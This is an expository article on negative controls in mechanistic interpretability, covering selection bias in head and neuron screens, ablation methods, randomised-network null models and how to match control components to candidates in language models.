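# Negative controls for candidate attention heads and neurons in mechanistic interpretability

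## What is a candidate head or neuron, and what does a negative control add?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, mostly language models of the kind behind chatbots. Researchers often test several hundred parts of a model, pick out a few that seem responsible for a behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and report that the behaviour weakens when they switch those parts, called candidates, off. A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed effect should be absent if the claim is right. Researchers use one to check whether switching off other parts would have weakened the behaviour just as much, or whether switching off the candidates also harms behaviours unrelated to the claim.

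*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into components, forming hypotheses about what the components do, and testing the hypotheses. Negative controls are part of the testing, but whether a control is fair depends on what the components are and how a researcher switches them off.

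### Heads, neurons and features

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It starts with a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

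Layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one token's position to another's. A head computes a value vector for each token so far, takes a weighted average of these vectors and multiplies the result, r, by an output matrix. The product goes into the residual stream. Software usually does the last step for all heads at once: it stacks the results end to end and multiplies the stack by one large matrix O, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that O splits into one block per head, so that for a layer of twelve heads

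O · [r₁, r₂, …, r₁₂] = O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O₁₂r₁₂

Each head therefore makes its own addition to the residual stream, and a researcher can remove one addition and leave the other eleven.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. It is tiny by current standards, and researchers still use it because testing every head takes little compute. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a complete study of its 144 heads in 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. Huang also warns that to remove one head, a researcher has to zero its slice of the stack before the output projection multiplies the stack by O. After the multiplication, every number mixes all twelve heads, so zeroing a head-sized slice removes a little of each. Huang found this mistake in an existing piece of code. Across the 144 heads, the effects of zeroing after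 the multiplication were almost uncorrelated with the effects of zeroing before it (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

An MLP layer processes each token position separately. It expands the residual-stream vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function, and projects the result back down. A neuron is one number in the longer vector; *Prune to Probe* (2026) defines it as a coordinate at the input of the down-projection. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it has 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in total. A screen of neurons must therefore test far more candidates than a screen of heads.

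Neither heads nor neurons are natural units of meaning. Sharkey and colleagues describe both as polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron, for example, may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses a model's internal vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a learned dictionary. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the dictionaries had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time, and recovered 93 to 99 per cent of the variance. The researchers ablated a feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream. Here, "component" means a head, neuron or feature.

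### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the rest of the model as usual. Different replacements remove different information.

Zero ablation, the simplest method, replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. But zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may receive a state unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant. For example, a common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model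 continues with "Mary". If the reference set consists of the same sentence with other names, mean ablation removes what a head contributes about these particular names but keeps what it contributes towards the next word being a name.

Mean ablation and resample ablation can give different results in a non-linear model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resample ablation, properly done, averages the effects of many replacements. If a researcher uses one method on the candidates and the other on the controls, a difference in the results may come from the methods rather than the components.

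Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same operation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves a component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces the same component's output with the saved one. If the logits shift from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The comparison excludes components that handle English grammar, or the fact that the answer is a place, because both prompts need them equally.

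Patching can be done in two directions. Putting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original one ("noising") shows which components are necessary for the behaviour. Putting original activations into a run on the altered prompt ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can give different results when components back each other up. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, although restoring one is enough to bring the behaviour back. In practice, backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, making the ablated component look less than a third as important as it is. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part in the behaviour.

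### The effect as a number

Let S be a score for the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts. The effect of component c is

effect(c) = S(intact model) − S(model with c ablated)

A positive effect means the component was helping the model's performance, and a negative effect means it was hurting it. Performance is commonly measured with one of three scores. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer gets the highest probability. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here the logit for Mary minus the logit for John.

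The measured effect of an ablation depends on the choice of metric. Suppose the intact model gives Mary a logit of 15 and John 12, and ablating a head changes these to 14 and 12.5. The logit difference falls from 3 to 1.5, an effect of 1.5. If all other tokens have negligible probability, Mary's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82, an effect of 0.15 in log-probability. Mary still has the higher logit, so the effect on accuracy is zero.

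Huang met this problem with GPT-2 small, which scored 99.5 per cent on a word-copying task and 0.0 per cent on simple addition. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and near 100 per cent it may hide a substantial loss of confidence. Log-probability still changed on both tasks, and Huang used it to rank the heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores. Where the scores disagree, they put most trust in the logit difference, because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits for "Mary" and "John" equally.

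The logit difference does not distinguish the removal of a specific function from generic damage to the model, which matters for negative controls. Any disturbance that pushes a model towards treating all tokens alike moves the difference towards zero. When the intact model prefers the right answer, this damage appears as a positive effect.

### From a screen to a final test

To find candidates, a researcher first screens every component by computing its effect, or an approximation that takes less compute, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Because the ranking is noisy, the top components score high partly by luck. A careful study therefore uses three separate sets of prompts: discovery data to pick candidates, replication data to check them, and held-out data for a single final test.

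Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed this pattern in Pythia 160M, a small model with 144 heads whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. For a period early in training, the model completes the store sentence with John, the repeated name. To find heads that cause this error, they replaced the output of each head separately and kept the 21 heads whose replacement improved the answer on two measures. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts, froze the selection, and tested it on names and sentence templates they had not used to choose the heads. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages over sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804. In the notation above, this is an effect of −0.804, which is negative because the heads had been lowering the logit difference.

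Other studies use different stages. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes a screen of 784 heads by where they direct their attention. The top 32 were then ablated individually on separate prompts, and eight of those qualified for a final test on 256 further prompts. Huang chose the five strongest heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on another 100.

Held-out data guard against candidates that did well only on the prompts used to select them, but not against generic damage from ablation. If ablating almost any five heads spoils the copying task, it will do so on new prompts too.

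### Two kinds of negative control

Laboratory scientists have long repeated experiments without the key ingredient, or measured something the treatment could not affect. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, extended this practice to epidemiology, where researchers often have to observe people without assigning treatments. Suppose older people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter. The vaccine may work, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. Researchers can check injuries from road accidents, which a flu vaccine cannot prevent. If vaccinated people have fewer of those too, something other than the vaccine explains that difference. Researchers can also keep deaths as the outcome but change the exposure, for example by checking whether people who had an eye test also died less often.

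Here, accident injuries are a negative-control outcome and the eye test is a negative-control exposure. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates Lipsitch and colleagues' two conditions for a valid control. It must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be subject to the same biases. A control that fails the second condition can show no effect even when the main result is biased.

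In an ablation study the exposure is the removal of particular components and the outcome is the behaviour score. Both kinds of control carry over:

| Kind of control | In an ablation study | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-control exposure | Control component: ablate other components and score the same behaviour | Any comparable disturbance would have lowered the score |
| Negative-control outcome | Wrong target: ablate the candidates and score another behaviour, answer or input | The candidates matter to whatever the model does |

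Control components are the more familiar kind of control. *Inherited Heads* (2026) describes random sets of heads from the candidates' layers as the standard negative control for claims about selected heads. Researchers do the same with smaller units. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares every result with the effect of the same intervention on 12 random neurons from the same layers as the candidates. *PhysSAE* (2026) compares each chosen dictionary feature with ten others of similar activity and size.

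A researcher can also intervene at the same place but leave out the information thought to produce the effect. Dahiya and Blondin did so in a patching experiment on the whole residual stream of the early Pythia model. They replaced the state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that had "Alice" there, and the logit difference rose by 0.953. When they inserted a random vector of the same length instead, the difference rose by 0.920. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from disrupting the old state, and very little came from the new name.

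A wrong target tests whether a head matters to tasks in general, which control components cannot show. A head in the first layer may feed nearly everything that follows, so ablating it would hurt copying far more than ablating a random head, but would also hurt every other task. Huang's results seem to partly fit this pattern. Four of the five selected heads sit in the first two layers. Ablating the selected heads hurt copying on held-out prompts by an average of 0.412, against 0.029 for random heads, but it also hurt addition by about 0.27. The evidence that they serve copying in particular did not hold up in a larger run.

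The analogy with epidemiology is loose in two places. First, the researcher chooses which head to ablate, so hidden differences between patients have no counterpart. The bias that candidates and controls must share comes mainly from the ablation itself: how many components the researcher removes, in which layers, and what replaces them. Second, controls rarely meet the requirement of no causal link in full, because a randomly drawn head usually does something. Huang's random heads had a small average effect, and with such controls the useful measure is how far the candidates' effects exceed theirs.

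A negative control that shows no effect can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a 2023 paper on the method's caveats, notes that two opposing biases may cancel and produce a null result. In a transformer, backup heads could similarly hide the effect of a control ablation by compensating for the damage. A control that shows a large effect may be reason enough to drop a claim. The procedure in *Prune to Probe* rejects any case in which random interventions change the score substantially, even when intervening on the chosen neurons changes it much more, on the grounds that a model so easily disturbed gives no evidence of a specific mechanism.

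## Why do top-ranked components look better than they are?

A screen keeps the components with the largest measured effects, and luck helps some of them to get there. A researcher measures an effect on a limited number of prompts, and other prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Write the measured effect of component i as

mᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ

Here θᵢ is the true effect, the average over all prompts of this kind, and eᵢ is the error from using only some of them. The standard error is the typical size of eᵢ. If the effect of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05.

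The measured score of a top-ranked head is probably too high, because an error that raises a head's score also helps it reach the top. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. The score of a head that the researcher chose in advance is as likely to be too low as too high.

### The best of 144 useless heads

Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters to some behaviour, so every θ is zero, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The probability that one head's measured effect stays below x standard errors is Φ(x), the area under the normal curve to the left of x. The probability that all n heads stay below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, and setting this to one half gives the median of the largest effect. For 144 heads, Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/144) ≈ 0.9952, so the median is about 2.59 standard errors. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.63. It rises to about 3.2 with 1,024 heads and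 about 4.2 with GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons.

A common approximation for this maximum, √(2 ln n), is too high for both 144 heads (3.15) and 1,024 heads (3.72). Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, use it to judge whether the largest number in a model's internal vector is unusual, and warn that it is only approximate.

With a standard error of 0.05, the best of the 144 useless heads would show an effect of about 0.13, and the best five would average about 0.11. If the researcher tested each of these five as if it were the only head studied, all five would typically pass the usual 5 per cent threshold of 1.64 standard errors. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem when the heads' errors are positively correlated. Every head runs on the same prompts, so an unusual set of prompts may raise many effects at once, and the largest then stands out less from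 the rest.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, because a brain scanner typically records from around 100,000 small volumes of tissue (voxels). Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called using the same data to select voxels and then test them "double dipping". They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42 per cent) contained such an analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result and the distortion may be small.

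The bias can also be very large. One demonstration used recordings from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then divided the data into a training half and a test half. On the test half, a simple classifier identified both the type of judgement and the kind of object with over 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. It did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers kept the test data out of the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant. An interpretability researcher who ranks heads on all the prompts and splits the prompts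 afterwards makes the same mistake.

Using strict statistics to select components does not prevent their effects from being overestimated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The true difference was zero, but the test found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected five. This happened because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A. The same bias arises if a researcher picks heads for their large effect on copying and then reuses those copying prompts to show that the heads affect copying more than arithmetic. The comparison will favour copying even if the heads affect both tasks equally.

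### How much of a lead to believe

How far the top heads will fall on new prompts depends on how much heads really differ. Let τ² be the variance of the true effects across heads, σ² the square of the standard error, and μ the effect of the average head. If true effects and errors are both roughly normal, the best estimate of a head's true effect is

μ + B · (m − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The shrinkage factor B is the true variance divided by the total variance. If B is 0.5, a head that measured 0.10 above the average head will probably turn out to be 0.05 above it.

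Nobody observes τ² directly, but a researcher can estimate B by splitting the prompts into two halves and measuring every head on each. Errors in the two halves are independent, so only the true effects make the two measurements agree, and their covariance is τ². Each half has twice the error variance of the full data. The correlation between the halves is therefore

r = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²)

This is the shrinkage factor for effects measured on one half. For effects measured on all the prompts, the factor is B = 2r/(1 + r), the Spearman–Brown formula. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this formula to a different measurement, the change in a model's accuracy on each question when the prompt contains irrelevant text. Among eight models on one benchmark, the lowest correlation between halves was 0.60, which gives B = 0.75 for the full data.

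Basavaraj and Kumar measured r for attention heads. They removed only the part of each head's output at a token that points in the same direction as the head's own value vector for that token, and recorded the change in the model's error at predicting text. Each half of the data contained 64 documents. The last two columns below follow from the formulas.

| Model | Heads | r between halves | B for all the data | True lead to expect from a measured lead of 0.10 |
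|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.795 | 0.89 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 0.419 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.531 | 0.69 | 0.069 |

The results are approximate, because Basavaraj and Kumar correlated ranks, while the formulas apply to the effects themselves. Still, the shrinkage factor differs widely between two models with the same number of heads and the same amount of data, so a researcher cannot carry it over from one model to another. Basavaraj and Kumar call an effect reliable when r is at least 0.6 and unresolvable when r is below 0.3. They add that an unresolvable effect does not show that two quantities are unrelated, because noise also hides real associations.

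Rankings can be very stable when the top heads score far above the noise. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranked 1,600 heads on data from 94 patients, then repeated the ranking on random halves of the data 200 times. The top eight heads from one half had 83 to 100 per cent of the importance of the top eight from the other half, depending on the ranking method.

The shrinkage formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed. If four heads produce nearly all of the effect and 140 produce none, the true effects are far from normal, and the formula shrinks the estimates for the four too much and the others too little. Measuring the chosen heads again on held-out data avoids this assumption. Dahiya and Blondin also separated the data used for the ablation itself. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages computed on one group of names and sentence templates and measured the effect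 on another, so the test sentences could not influence the averages.

### A screen of 1,000 heads

Retesting on fresh data also shortens the list of candidates. For example, a model might have 1,000 heads, of which 20 contribute to the behaviour and 980 have no effect on it. A head passes the screen if its effect is significant at the 5 per cent level, so each head with no effect has a 5 per cent chance of passing (the false-positive rate). In this example, each contributing head has a 60 per cent chance of passing (the power of the test). The researcher then repeats the test on a second set of prompts.

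| Stage | Real heads | Useless heads | Length of list | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 98% |
| Pass discovery | 12 | 49 | 61 | 80% |
| Pass discovery and replication | 7.2 | 2.45 | 9.65 | 25% |
| Pass a third set as well | 4.3 | 0.12 | 4.4 | 3% |

About 61 heads pass the discovery screen, and four-fifths of them do nothing. About 9.7 also pass the replication test, but about a quarter of those are still false. This share depends heavily on how rare real heads are. With 5 real heads instead of 20, about 4.3 heads would pass both tests, and 58 per cent of them would be false. Since nobody knows the number of real heads in advance, a researcher cannot calculate the share of false candidates from the significance threshold alone.

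Each extra test also discards real heads, and only 4.3 of the original 20 remain after the third. Splitting the data makes real heads harder to detect. In this example, a power of 60 per cent means that a real head's true effect is 1.9 standard errors on one set of prompts, and pooling two sets raises this to 2.7. A single test on the pooled prompts, with a threshold strict enough that the same 2.45 useless heads pass, would find 9.0 real ones instead of 7.2. But it would leave no unused prompts for measuring the size of their effects.

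### Correcting for the number of heads

A researcher can instead raise the threshold until the chance of even one false candidate is below 5 per cent. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this gives 0.035 per cent per test, and a head has to reach 3.4 standard errors. For 1,000 heads, the threshold is 3.9. With this correction, an average of only 0.5 real heads in the example above would pass using one set of prompts, or 2.3 using two sets pooled.

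In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues used the correction in an early study of attention heads in transformers trained on protein sequences, where amino acids take the place of words. For each of the 20 standard amino acids, they found the head that directed the largest share of its strong attention weights to that amino acid, and compared this share with the amino acid's frequency. Because they reported the best of all the heads, they set the number of tests equal to the number of heads. In their main model, which has 144 heads, the best head for every amino acid easily passed the corrected test. One head directed 98.3 per cent of its strong attention to proline, which makes up 4.6 per cent of the sequences.

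They also built a null model, which should lack the pattern in question, by randomly reordering the attention weights from each token. For each of the 20 amino acids, the best head in this scrambled model still exceeded the background frequency. For proline it reached only 7.6 per cent, so the original finding stands. For glutamine, the best head in the real model directed 7.1 per cent of its attention to the amino acid, against a background of 3.8 per cent, a significant difference after the Bonferroni correction. But the best head in the scrambled model reached 9.2 per cent.

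Part of the scrambled model's advantage over the background comes from picking the best of many heads. Another likely reason is that some heads have strong weights mainly in proteins rich in a particular amino acid, a pattern that reordering within a protein does not change. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of heads that Vig and colleagues tested, but it does not show whether the background frequency was the right baseline. They studied where heads direct attention and did not claim that the heads cause the model's predictions.

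### What fresh prompts cannot repair

So far, every false candidate has been a head that does nothing. Suppose instead that ablating 50 of the 980 other heads causes generic damage, and that the test detects it 60 per cent of the time, as often as it detects a real contribution.

| Stage | Serve the behaviour | Cause generic damage | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 20 | 50 | 930 |
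| Pass discovery | 12 | 30 | 46.5 |
| Pass discovery and replication | 7.2 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Pass a third set as well | 4.3 | 10.8 | 0.1 |

Replication removes the heads that do nothing, as before, but it removes damaging heads and heads that serve the behaviour at the same rate. Five damaging heads therefore remain for every two that serve the behaviour, however many times the researcher repeats the test. Larger samples give the damaging heads a better chance of passing. In the equation at the start, new prompts reduce e, but generic damage is part of θ, so the researcher needs a negative control to detect it.

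Huang's ranking of GPT-2 small's heads was almost identical on discovery and held-out prompts (a correlation of 0.974), but Huang could not rule out that generic disruption caused part of the effect.

Basavaraj and Kumar found an equally stable measurement with a large non-specific part. They computed how closely each head's output at a token points in the direction of the head's own value vector for that token. The results for two halves of the data correlated at 0.99 or more in each of three models. But when they replaced the token's value vector with that of a random earlier token, 48 to 63 per cent of the similarity remained across nine models with 5,408 heads in total. Much of the similarity was therefore not specific to the token. The measurement also did not reliably predict which heads mattered, since its correlation with the effect of the intervention was 0.46 in GPT-2 and −0.03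 in Pythia-410M.

Neuroscience also has a similar problem. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) argues that many studies present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they do not test the discovery against a benchmark model that already includes that knowledge. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade.

### Random genes that predict survival

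The clearest example of a non-specific effect that replicates comes from cancer research. Researchers who study a biological mechanism often collect the genes that respond to it into a "signature", show that the signature's activity in tumours predicts how long patients live, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument with negative controls. In data from 295 breast cancer patients, survival was significantly associated with signatures of laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice.

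They then made signatures from randomly drawn genes. Of these, 77 per cent predicted survival at the 5 per cent significance level, as did over 90 per cent of those with more than 100 genes. They also compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random ones of the same size. They confirmed that 42 of the published signatures were associated with survival, but only 18 of the 47 did better than 95 per cent of the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the median random signature.

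The cause was cell division. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the activity of 58 per cent of the genes in the data correlated with an index of growth that Venet and colleagues built from 131 genes. Once they adjusted for this index, most of the association with survival disappeared, for both published and random signatures. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough, because many other genes carry the same information.

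Testing the signatures on new patients would not have revealed the problem. When Venet and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second group of patients and with a second measure of outcome, the strengths of the 47 signatures correlated at 0.97 or higher across all combinations. The ranking was reproducible, but it mostly reflected how closely each signature tracked tumour growth.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which proposed a new signature, objected that the three unrelated signatures were only weakly associated with survival, that Venet and colleagues had counted associations in either direction, and that they had tested those three on one group of patients. It argued that a random signature that does well in one group will fail in others. As evidence, it reported that signatures optimised by computer on one group were extremely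 strong there and useless elsewhere. Testing on new patients reveals this selection effect, but it does not rule out signatures that predict survival in every group because they track tumour growth. In the second group of patients, about half of a large collection of signatures from all fields of biomedicine still predicted survival.

A later study, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, assessed signatures by comparing them with random ones. It found that published cancer signatures were more significant than random ones, and that most random signatures were no longer significant. The second finding is expected, because only about 5 per cent of random signatures can be in the top 5 per cent of random signatures. The more favourable result for published signatures does not contradict the case for negative controls, because it comes from a comparison with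 random genes.

### Randomised networks as null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of voxels they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) claims that interpretability has the same problem because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

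*Dead Salmons* cites examples from several kinds of method. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues reported that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, could still look convincing after the network's weights were randomised. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found apparently interpretable sparse-autoencoder features in randomly initialised transformers, and Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits in toy models, including random ones. *Dead Salmons* adds a small example using 300 film reviews and BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. Some directions in the model's internal vectors correlated with whether a review was positive, at the uncorrected 5 per cent level. The paper notes that correcting for multiple tests would remove these correlations. The harder cases are results far above chance but no better than a random network would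 give.

Its remedy is to apply the same method to a trained network and to many altered versions of it, and to ask how the trained network ranks among them. Different alterations test for different things:

| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the result |
| Random weights in chosen layers | The result does not depend on what those layers learned |
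| Random rotation of the internal vectors | Any set of directions would have served as well |
| Checkpoint from partway through training | The result was already there before training finished |
| Shuffled labels | The method finds patterns in arbitrary labels |

The paper tests the approach on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than chance at every layer of trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than in 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech did better than in the random copies only in the middle layers. The paper does not conclude that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the words themselves and is preserved by random layers.

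A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's internal vectors for their names. The vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45 per cent of the variation. The outputs of randomised layers explained about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

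*Dead Salmons* presents a further problem as deeper than false positives. Suppose two parts of a network both copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Each part alone reproduces the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so a test on those inputs cannot show which part explains it. Comparing against a randomised network does not help, because both explanations would beat it. Forcing each part on in turn while the input is off does help in this example. The output comes on both times, which shows that it depends on both parts.

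Randomised networks are also less useful for ablation than for probes. A network with random weights cannot copy a word or choose between Mary and John, so ablation has no performance to reduce. Ablating almost any head in a trained model would have a larger effect. Vig and colleagues had a similar problem with their protein models. They first tried a null model with random weights, but none of its attention weights was strong enough to enter the analysis, so they scrambled the trained model's attention instead. The corresponding choice for an ablation study is to take the controls from the trained model, where ablating other heads can also reduce performance.

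## Which random components make a fair comparison?

Controls taken from the trained model make a fair comparison only if removing them causes about as much generic damage as removing the candidates. Heads in the same model differ greatly in this respect, so five heads drawn from anywhere in the model may be a poor comparison for five candidates. Researchers therefore match the controls to the candidates on certain properties, so that those properties cannot explain why ablating one set does more harm.

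| Property to match | Explanation that the match removes |
|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing more components does more harm |
| Number in each layer | Any heads in these layers matter as much |
| Shared key-value group | Any head with access to the same information matters as much |
| Attention to the relevant tokens | Any head that reads these tokens matters as much |
| Output size | Removing any contribution of this size does as much harm |
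| Firing frequency (neurons and features) | The controls were inactive on the test prompts |
| Activation size (neurons and features) | Ablating the controls changed the model's state less |

A match helps only if the property affects the behaviour score. Matching on anything else shrinks the control pool without making the comparison fairer.

### Number and layer

Some studies match random heads to candidates on number alone. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, looked for heads that attend from one word to another along grammatical links. They made two lists, each with the top 10 per cent of a model's heads for one kind of link. To disable a head, they spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens except the first, whose weight they left unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered accuracy at predicting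 the last word of a passage by 4.7 percentage points for one list and 25.2 for the other. Disabling both lists together lowered it by 33.0 points, but the combined list is also longer. Disabling an equally long list of heads drawn uniformly at random from the model lowered accuracy less. The number of heads therefore does not explain the result, but the random heads may have come from less sensitive layers.

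Random controls can mislead when they come from different layers than the candidates. Suppose a researcher has five candidate heads in GPT-2 small, two in the first layer and three in the tenth, and none has a specific role in the behaviour. Ablating any first-layer head lowers the score by 0.20, ablating any other head lowers it by 0.01, and the effects add up, so ablating all five candidates lowers the score by 0.43. Five heads drawn at random from the other 139 include an average of 0.36 first-layer heads, and ablating them lowers the score by an average of 0.12. The difference of 0.31 arises entirely because the candidates include more first-layer heads, but it could be mistaken for evidence that they have a specific role in the behaviour. If the researcher instead draws two controls from the first layer and three from the tenth, ablating them also lowers the score by 0.43.

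The random set has to contain the same number of components in each layer as the candidate set. Matching the average depth is not enough, because one head in the first layer and one in the eleventh have the same average depth as two in the sixth.

### Shared values, attention and output size

A head computes its attention by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. In many current models, several heads in a layer compute separate queries but share their keys and values. A layer of 32 heads might have eight groups of four. If a control comes from the candidate's own group, both heads use the same value vectors, so a difference in effect must come from where they attend or how their output matrices transform the result. The researcher has to remove only one head's output, because removing the shared values would also disable the candidate. Small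 groups also limit the choice of controls. If two heads in a group of four are candidates, only two heads remain as controls.

Candidate heads may have a larger effect than controls only because of where they attend. In the sentence about Mary and John, heads that attend to the names may matter more than heads that attend to punctuation, whatever they do with the names. If the controls attend to the names as strongly as the candidates do, attention alone cannot explain the candidates' larger effect.

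Output size is the length of the vector that a head adds to the residual stream. Removing a long vector usually disturbs later layers more than removing a short one. A researcher can measure output size on a set of prompts, or estimate it from the weights alone by using the norm (overall size) of the head's block of the output projection. The two measures may select different controls, since a head with large weights can produce a small output on a particular kind of prompt.

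### Neurons and features

Most heads add something at every token, but most dictionary features are inactive at any given token. In a dictionary of 6,144 features with 32 active at a time, a randomly drawn feature is active at about 0.5 per cent of tokens. If a researcher ablates ten random features, there is about a 95 per cent chance that none of them is active at a given token and the ablation changes nothing there. Almost any feature that is active on the test prompts would have a larger effect than such a control.

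A control feature needs to be similar to the candidate in firing frequency, which is the share of tokens at which a feature is active, and in activation size when active. Matching average activation is not enough, because a feature that is active at 1 per cent of tokens with a value of 10 has the same average as one that is active at 10 per cent with a value of 1, but ablating the first makes a change ten times as large at a tenth as many tokens. Control neurons need to match on the same two measures. In models whose neurons are rarely exactly zero, the researcher also has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as active.

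Another possible control is a random vector with the same norm as the feature's contribution, like the one Dahiya and Blondin inserted into the residual stream. It matches the size of the disturbance, but later layers may barely use that direction. Real features of similar frequency and size are probably a stricter control.

### Drawing the controls

For heads, the procedure is as follows:

1. Remove every candidate from the control pool, including candidates that the final test leaves out.
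2. Count the candidates in each layer.
3. To match on a further property, measure it for every head on prompts that play no part in the test, and sort each layer's heads into a few bins.
4. From each layer, or each bin within a layer, draw as many heads at random as there are candidates. Draw without replacement, because a head drawn twice would leave the control set one head short.
5. Return the drawn heads to the pool and repeat for the next control set.
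6. Ablate every control set in the same way as the candidates and on the same prompts.
7. Check that the controls really do resemble the candidates on the matched properties.

Step 1 excludes the whole candidate list from the control pool. If 61 heads pass the screen and the researcher tests the top five, the other 56 still stay out of the pool. Some of them may contribute to the behaviour, and using those as controls would hide a true effect.

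If two candidates are in the first layer of GPT-2 small and three are in the tenth, matching controls by layer leaves ten heads to choose from in the first layer and nine in the tenth. This allows 45 × 84 = 3,780 different control sets, compared with about 402 million if the controls can come from any layer. Matching on another property shrinks the pool further. Sorting a layer's 12 heads into five bins by that property leaves two or three per bin, including the candidates, so a researcher can rarely match on everything and has to choose the properties most likely to affect the score.

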